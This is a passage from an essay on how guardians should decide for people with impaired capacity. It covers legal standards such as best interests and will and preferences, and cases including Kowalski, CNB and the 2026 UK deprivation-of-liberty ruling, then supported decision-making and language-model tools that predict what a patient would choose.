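The demand for evidence rules out some measures that seem sensible. Nursing homes have used physical restraints and bed rails to protect residents from falls, but Pope cites evidence that these don't reduce injuries from falls and do increase the risk that residents will become trapped and suffocate. A kind nurse who raised the rails without checking the evidence could have endangered the person she was trying to protect. The last condition favours narrow, temporary limits, such as closing a river to rafters only until a storm passes.

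Pope's third condition is the hardest for a guardian to apply, because she has to judge how much something matters to someone else. Pope concludes that a ban on cigarettes would be justified, partly because he thinks smokers have little at stake in being free to smoke, but a smoker who looks forward to his evening cigarette might disagree.

Pope's presumption against interfering makes sense for competent adults. His conditions don't cover toddlers, whose choices are not autonomous enough, and it would be dangerous for parents to wait for strong evidence before taking a feverish toddler to hospital. For a ward like T, whose wishes are clear and consistent but whose capacity is impaired, his conditions are a useful guide even if they are not strict requirements.

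### What the numbers leave out

The calculations assume there is a fact about what is good for the ward. If Rupina, the contented woman who had refused treatment in advance, really has two conflicting sets of interests, her guardian can't become surer by learning more about her. It may also matter whose standard the guardian uses. *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes between judging a person's mistakes by the values she would hold under suitable conditions and judging them by a standard outside her point of view. The son might be 95% sure that the care home is better for his father's health but only 50% sure that his father, thinking clearly, would consider it a better life. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli and colleagues (2025) allow for options that a person can't rank against each other, in which case deferring has a range of possible values instead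 of a single one.

The calculations also assume that the ward can give an informative answer. An infant can't answer, although her parents can learn something from her crying. Some adults agree to whatever anyone proposes. If the father always says yes, he is never mistaken when his son is right and always mistaken when his son is wrong. Deferring to him is then worth 1, the same as not asking. The typed answers in facilitated communication were just as uninformative.

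Finally, the basic formula leaves out any harm from being overruled itself. Suppose this harm is 4 for the father, however well the move turns out. His son then has to be more than (20 + 4) ÷ 30, or 80%, sure instead of two-thirds. If the harm is 10, as large as the benefit of a successful move, no amount of certainty is enough. This harm varies greatly between people. It is probably tiny for a toddler whose mother takes away a bottle of bleach, and it may be zero for the many hospital patients who would rather have their family and doctor decide.

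## What do law and practice do to keep guardians from getting it wrong?

A son who is too sure of himself will get a wrong answer from any formula, because he chooses the numbers that go into it. The law can't make him less sure, but it can require him to ask his father certain questions before acting, and to justify himself to someone who doesn't share his confidence. Since the 1980s, lawmakers in many countries have increasingly required guardians to find out what their wards want, rather than letting them decide what is best.

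### From best interests to will and preferences

In 1989 the House of Lords, then the highest court in England, considered whether doctors could sterilise F, a 36-year-old woman with a serious intellectual disability. The judges ruled that doctors could treat an adult who could not consent if the treatment was in her best interests, and that a treatment met this test if a responsible body of doctors would support it. A doctor could therefore meet the test without knowing what F cared about.

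The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, kept the best interests standard but changed what a guardian has to do to meet it. Anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity must work through a checklist. Its main steps are:

1. Don't rely merely on the person's age, appearance, condition or behaviour.
2. Consider whether she may regain capacity, and when.
3. Involve her in the decision as fully as possible.
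4. Consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity.
5. Consider the beliefs and values that would probably influence her if she could decide.
6. Consult her carers and other people interested in her welfare, where practicable.

The first step is meant to stop carers from underestimating people because of a diagnosis, and the last lets a guardian who is projecting his own ideals hear from someone with different ones. In 2013 the judge Lady Hale said the purpose of the test is to consider matters from the patient's point of view. But the Act doesn't rank the items on the list, so a guardian can record a woman's wish to go home, weigh it against her safety and still get the balance wrong. In 2017 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reform, proposed giving wishes particular weight, but Parliament has not adopted this.

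The United Nations went further in its Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006. Under Article 12, disabled people have the same right as everyone else to make decisions that the law recognises, and governments must provide the support they need to do so. In its first General Comment, published in 2014, the committee that monitors the convention interpreted this article as requiring governments to abolish substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for a disabled person on the basis of her supposed best interests. The committee said that if nobody can establish what a person wants after significant efforts, those around her should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences".

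Suppose an unconscious man needs his leg amputated to save his life, and he has told everyone for years that he would rather die than lose it. Under the best interests standard, his guardian has to consider what he said but could still conclude that he would be better off alive. Under the committee's standard, the guardian has to work out what he wants from what he has said and done, and then follow it. The committee's standard is close to substituted judgment, but it also covers people who have never had legal capacity and gives weight to what someone communicates now.

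Under the committee's standard, a guardian's opinion of what is good for her ward no longer decides anything, which limits the damage she can do if that opinion is wrong. She can still misunderstand what he wants, as relatives do about a third of the time in medical studies. She can also understand him correctly and carry out a wish that is bad for him. Partly for this reason, many governments have not accepted the committee's reading. The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026) reports that Ireland will keep its reservation to the convention.

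### When a person's will is divided

The psychiatrist George Szmukler objects that a person's will and her preferences can conflict. In *"Capacity", "best interests", "will and preferences"* (2019), he uses "will" for someone's deeply held and fairly stable values and commitments, and "preferences" for what she wants at the moment. The two usually match. But suppose a woman has saved for twenty years so that her daughter can go to university, and during an episode of mania she wants to give all the money to a man she met on a train. Her bank can't follow an instruction to respect her will and preferences, because the two now conflict.

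Szmukler would generally give priority to the will. He thinks others may override the woman's present preference if illness has undermined her ability to decide and if doing so serves what she deeply cares about. He would apply the same test to everyone, including people with no psychiatric diagnosis, such as a patient who is confused after an operation. He also favours asking people with recurring illnesses to write down, while they are well, what they want others to do in the next crisis.

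Defenders of the General Comment reply that this brings back the test of mental capacity that the committee rejected. The committee objected that officials apply such tests mainly to disabled people, and that the tests work only if an assessor can see accurately into another person's mind. Szmukler's proposal answers the first objection in principle, but doctors would probably still question the choices of psychiatric patients more often than other people's. The second objection is harder to answer, because a guardian who can appeal to a ward's deeper will can set aside almost anything the ward says. People also change, so a woman who gives away her savings may no longer want what she had wanted for twenty years.

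In 2010, the Canadian scholars Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner proposed instead that if nobody can tell what a person wants, even with support, a facilitator would decide for her but would have to follow the best available account of her wishes. This works for someone who is unconscious or whom nobody has learned to understand, but it doesn't help much with the woman on the train, who is expressing her wishes clearly.

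Szmukler's objection seems right about cases like hers, where the conflict is stark and the evidence of both the person's usual values and their illness is good. Many real cases are less clear. The Irish Times' *Judge appoints independent decision makers instead of siblings* (2024) describes a woman with dementia whom a solicitor visited several times to find out what she wanted. She told him that she dreaded going into a nursing home, but added that "it might come to that". On the last visit she was "too stressed" to talk. Her remark could express a considered willingness to move or just resignation, and the solicitor could not determine which by applying either Szmukler's distinction or the committee's standard.

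Her siblings could have offered an interpretation, but they were going to inherit from her, and one brother had lived rent-free in her house for about two years. The judge appointed independent people to make decisions for her, which removed the conflict of interest but meant that the people deciding knew her less well.

### Finding out what a ward wants

Courts have sometimes gone years without examining a ward's wishes. Sharon Kowalski, a teacher in Minnesota, suffered severe brain injuries in a car crash in November 1983. She had lived for about four years with her partner, Karen Thompson, but her parents didn't know they were a couple. A court made her father, Donald Kowalski, her guardian. In July 1985 he stopped Thompson's visits and moved his daughter to a nursing home five hours' drive away.

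Relatives and nursing home staff had testified that Kowalski seemed sad after Thompson's visits, and an appeal court accepted this as a reason to end them. But she might have been sad because she enjoyed the visits and they were over. In 1988 a judge asked specialists to find out whether Kowalski could express a wish about seeing Thompson. They decided that she could, and the visits resumed in January 1989.

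Even then, the trial judge gave the guardianship to a family friend in 1991, though he accepted that Kowalski consistently said "St. Cloud with Karen" when asked where she would like to live. That December, the Minnesota Court of Appeals overturned his decision and appointed Thompson. It ruled that courts should give great weight to a ward's preference of guardian if medical evidence shows she can express one.

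Donald Kowalski may have sincerely believed he was protecting his daughter, but he also refused to accept that she was gay. A court doesn't have to decide how much of his conduct came from love and how much from prejudice before it asks the ward what she wants. The Minnesota rule is weak because it helps only wards who are asked, and it took more than four years for anyone to ask Kowalski's daughter.

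In October 2026 the Irish Supreme Court considered who has to do the asking. The case, *In the Matter of CNB*, concerned a woman born in 1996 whom the court called Ava. She has schizophrenia, autism and a learning disability. According to Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court*, she spent about five years in a psychiatric unit in Galway before moving in 2022 to a residential centre in County Meath, which her mother thought was too far from home. Later that year a court made her a ward, although her mother and half-sister objected.

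Ireland is phasing out wardship under its Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, so Ava, who was a ward, needed a new arrangement. A public official, the General Solicitor, was managing her affairs as her "committee", the Irish term for a ward's guardian. The committee instructed a solicitor, who asked the High Court to appoint a decision-making representative for Ava from an official panel. Ava's half-sister, who wanted to be the representative for personal matters, told the court that Ava wanted their father in that role. The section of the Act that applies to this choice, quoted in Irish Legal News' *Another milestone for assisted decision-making in Ireland*, requires a court to take account of the person's known will and preferences and of the value of preserving family relationships. The High Court appointed someone from the panel.

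Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (2026) reproduces the conclusions of Ms Justice Hyland, who gave the leading judgment. She rejected the half-sister's argument that Ava needed her own lawyer, separate from the committee's. A ward can't instruct a solicitor in Irish law, and the committee is supposed to have no interests apart from hers. So the committee must ensure, as far as possible, that someone finds out what Ava wants and puts it before the judge, and the solicitor must advise the committee of this duty. The court sent the case back for another hearing.

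The ruling prevents a guardian from giving the judge only his own view as if it were the ward's. It still relies on him to report her disagreement fairly. If he believes Ava's wish for her father is a symptom or a passing mood, he may mention it in a way that makes it easy for a judge to ignore. A separate advocate would have less reason to do this but could also misunderstand her.

### When contentment counts as consent

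The UK Supreme Court has given more legal force to the wishes of people who lack capacity, and disability charities are alarmed. The case was about who counts as deprived of liberty. Under the court's 2014 *Cheshire West* decision, a person was deprived of liberty if she lacked the capacity to agree to her living arrangements, was under continuous supervision and control, and was not free to leave, whether or not she was happy. In England and Wales, such a person was entitled to independent assessments, a representative and a way to challenge her placement in court.

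The UK Supreme Court overruled that decision in June 2026. Its summary of *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) explains that a person who lacks legal capacity may still give "valid consent" to confinement. She needs only enough awareness of her living arrangements to know and communicate whether she is happy with them. Nobody may infer consent if there is serious doubt about what she feels.

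Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, describe how the judges applied this to MEG, one of the people in the 2014 case. She lived in a small residential home and took tranquillisers. She had outbursts, and staff sometimes physically restrained her. The judges thought she was happy there and had shown no wish to leave, and that the tranquillisers had not stopped her from forming a view. They concluded that she had not been deprived of her liberty.

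The ruling corrects the mistaken assumption that someone who can't weigh up a tenancy agreement has no opinion worth hearing about where she lives. It also spares contented people some intrusive assessments. The old system was badly overloaded. *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* (Walker, 2026) reports that England had 13,000 cases in the year before *Cheshire West* and 364,900 applications in 2024–25.

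But the ruling makes it more dangerous to mistake resignation for contentment. A resident who has stopped asking to go out may lose the independent visitor who might have noticed that she had given up. The staff who decide whether to refer her case are also the most likely to misread her. Oliver Lewis, a barrister who represented three charities in the case, told Walker that people who don't use speech might be misunderstood, and that others may be too afraid of their carers to say what they want. The National Autistic Society's *‘The biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation’* (2026) adds that some residents have never known a life without heavy restrictions, so their acceptance may be an adaptive preference.

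The judges also held that keeping people in one place doesn't deprive them of anything if they are so profoundly disabled that they can't conceive of leaving. That may be true of someone in a minimally conscious state. The ruling gives a carer more reason to be careful before deciding that a silent resident has no wish to go anywhere, because the resident can't contradict her.

The government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), is meant to limit these risks. It warns staff that compliance is not consent, and suggests they ask how they know what a person "actually understands and wants". They should look out for sedation, fear, pressure and a wish not to be a burden, and may need to visit several times. Staff should refer the case if the person seems content on some days but not others. The advice is good, but busy staff may not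 have time to follow it.

People who object clearly should still get protection. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026) describes an October 2026 case in which a woman known as BW was objecting "as loudly and frequently as her condition enables her to do". The judge called her situation "the very exemplar" of why the state must provide safeguards. T, who asked for many months to go home, would presumably qualify too.

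### Helping a person decide for herself

In supported decision-making, a disabled person makes her own decision with help from someone she trusts, who has no power to choose for her. If she is choosing where to live, her supporter might explain the options in simple words or pictures, go with her to see each place, remind her afterwards what she liked, and tell the landlord what she has decided.

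Ireland's 2015 Act provides several levels of help. A decision-making assistant helps a person get information, understand it and communicate her choice. A co-decision-maker makes certain decisions jointly with her. He must go along with her wishes unless serious harm to her or someone else is reasonably foreseeable, so he can't veto a choice just because he thinks he knows a better way for her to live. A court appoints a representative to decide for her only if she couldn't make the decision even with this help.

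Support is a good remedy for ignorance on both sides. The person learns about consequences she hadn't foreseen, and the people around her learn what she cares about. Support also stops them from deciding that she can't make a choice when no one has tried explaining it to her.

There is much less evidence on whether people end up with better lives. Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell (2013), in *Supported Decision-Making: A Viable Alternative to Guardianship?*, found very little research on how supported decision-making works in practice or whether it achieves its aims. Australian organisations ran several pilot schemes between 2010 and 2015. Participants often reported more confidence and more say in their lives, but the schemes were small, and organisers had trouble finding supporters for isolated people, who may need them most.

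The best trials concern a related practice in psychiatry, the joint crisis plan. A patient who is well enough meets the clinical team, with an independent person to help, and they write down what should happen if she becomes ill again. Henderson and colleagues randomly assigned 160 patients in England to make such a plan or receive ordinary care (*Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry*, 2004). Over fifteen months, doctors used compulsory powers on 13% of the patients with plans and 27% of the others.

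A larger trial, *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment for people with psychosis* (Thornicroft et al., 2013), followed 569 patients and found almost no difference in compulsory admissions, with 18% of those with plans admitted and 20% of those without. Many clinicians had not taken the planning meetings seriously, which may explain the result but also suggests that such plans would fare similarly in an ordinary clinic. *Interventions to Reduce Compulsory Psychiatric Admissions* (de Jong et al., 2016) pooled four trials of plans and other advance statements and estimated that they reduced compulsory admissions by 23%.

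Some patients later agree that they needed to be in hospital, so fewer forced admissions are not always better. None of these figures measures whether doctors understood their patients' interests more accurately. There are few randomised trials of support for people with dementia or intellectual disabilities, so claims that it works for them are based mostly on interviews and small pilots.

Support also allows errors that are hard to see from outside. Suppose a sister helps her brother choose between a group home and a flat. She believes he would be lonely in the flat, so she calls the group home "friendly" and the flat "a long way from everyone". He picks the group home. She has made the decision, but everyone else believes he did, and no court will review it. Kohn and colleagues worry that supporters could gain a guardian's influence in this way without the accountability. The devoted helpers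 in facilitated communication went further and unknowingly wrote their clients' answers.

Steering is hard to avoid entirely, because any description of two homes leaves something out, but other people can test for it. A second supporter, who doesn't know what the brother chose, could take him to see both places and describe them in a different order. If he changes his mind, his first answer may have largely reflected his sister's preference. Someone should also ask him about the decision when his sister isn't in the room.

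### The dignity of risk

A supporter who helps someone make a choice may still panic when that person makes a dangerous one. In Sweden in the late 1960s, Bengt Nirje organised a club for people with and without intellectual disabilities. The members planned an outing, went on it, and met afterwards to discuss how it had gone. Nirje asked the members without disabilities not to interfere, even if the others were making a mistake.

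The American disability advocate Robert Perske named the idea "the dignity of risk" in a 1972 article. He argued that people grow by trying things at which they might fail, and that carers who remove every danger also remove this chance to grow. He wrote that there can be "crippling indignity in safety". He was defending prudent risks, and did not think anyone should face certain disaster.

Perske's idea is a good corrective for guardians who count only injuries. It helps less with a care home manager who already knows what residents lose by staying indoors but fears being blamed if one falls. He needs an employer who will support him after an accident. Some homes record the risk, the reason for taking it and the resident's own view, so that relatives can't later accuse staff of carelessness.

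A guardian can't tell from the principle which risks are prudent. Staff who don't want to spend time helping a man can also use it to excuse neglect, by describing his unwashed clothes and missed meals as his choice. And it applies to risks that a person takes, not those that a guardian takes on his behalf. In December 2025 the Court of Protection considered EF, a 44-year-old man with Down's syndrome who needed kidney dialysis three times a week. He had missed or cut short so many sessions that he was in danger of sudden death. His father, who was his main carer, distrusted doctors and believed the dialysis was unnecessary. The father seems to have been wrong about how to keep EF well, and EF could have died as a result. The judge approved moving EF to supported accommodation.

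### Programs that predict what a patient would choose

These arrangements are little help when a patient is unconscious and left no instructions. Her family has to guess what she would want, and surrogates guess correctly only 68% of the time. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed helping families with a computer program called a patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public which treatments they would want in various illnesses, and record facts such as their age and sex. The program would then use the answers of people similar to the patient to estimate what she would choose.

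Critics objected that this treats a patient as a member of a group. Even if most women of twenty-six would refuse a feeding tube, this woman may have had her own reasons for wanting one. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore suggests taking a general language model and training it further on the patient's own emails, medical records, answers to questionnaires and similar material. Engineers could give the medical material more weight by training the model on it more often than on her shopping history. Doctors and relatives could then ask the resulting "digital psychological twin" what she would want.

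The program would also estimate how strongly she held each preference and how she would like others to make the decision. The second estimate matters for the many patients who would rather leave the decision to their family and doctor.

There is little evidence yet on how well such programs work. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues had not finished a detailed prototype of their own when they wrote *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), but they report that other researchers had built a similar program that was up to 70.6% accurate. That is slightly above the usual figure for surrogates, but the two figures come from different studies, so they don't show that the program would predict a given patient's preferences better than the patient's daughter would. A raw accuracy figure also doesn't show how much the program had learned about individual patients.

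Earp and colleagues were replying to more than fifteen published responses to their 2024 proposal. Some critics doubted that language models are reliable enough, because irrelevant changes to a question's wording can change the answer. Earp and colleagues accept this but note that people are also sensitive to wording, and that researchers can test ways to reduce the effect. Two sceptics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had thought it too optimistic to expect a working program soon, but later helped build the one that reached 70.6%.

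Starke and Jox also argued that a program can't understand the reasons behind a patient's preferences as someone who has shared her life can. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what "understanding" means, and that people don't always reach their preferences by reasoning. A family may still want to know the reasons as well as the correct answer. If a daughter knows that her mother would refuse a ventilator because the mother watched her own sister die on one, the daughter can tell whether the same reason applies to a two-day stay in intensive care. If a program gave only a percentage, the family couldn't check this.

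Other critics worried about privacy, cost, and damage to family relationships. A son might stop talking to his mother about her wishes because he expects the program to predict them, or defer to its prediction even when he has good reason to think it is wrong. Social media posts may also be poor evidence, since people write them for an audience.

The program's predictions are as hard to check as a relative's, because an unconscious patient can't confirm either. Even if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues would therefore test both programs and relatives on people who can still answer, including, where possible, patients who are about to lose capacity.

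At best, a predictor would reduce mistakes about what a patient would have chosen. It would not show whether the choice was good for her, or whether she would still make it now. If it were trained on everything Margo wrote before she had dementia, it would probably predict that she would refuse the antibiotics. Her guardian would still have to decide whether to follow that prediction when she was enjoying her afternoons.

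Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style proposed a use of the program that avoids some of these difficulties. It would draft an advance directive while a person is well, so that she can correct any mistakes about what she wants.
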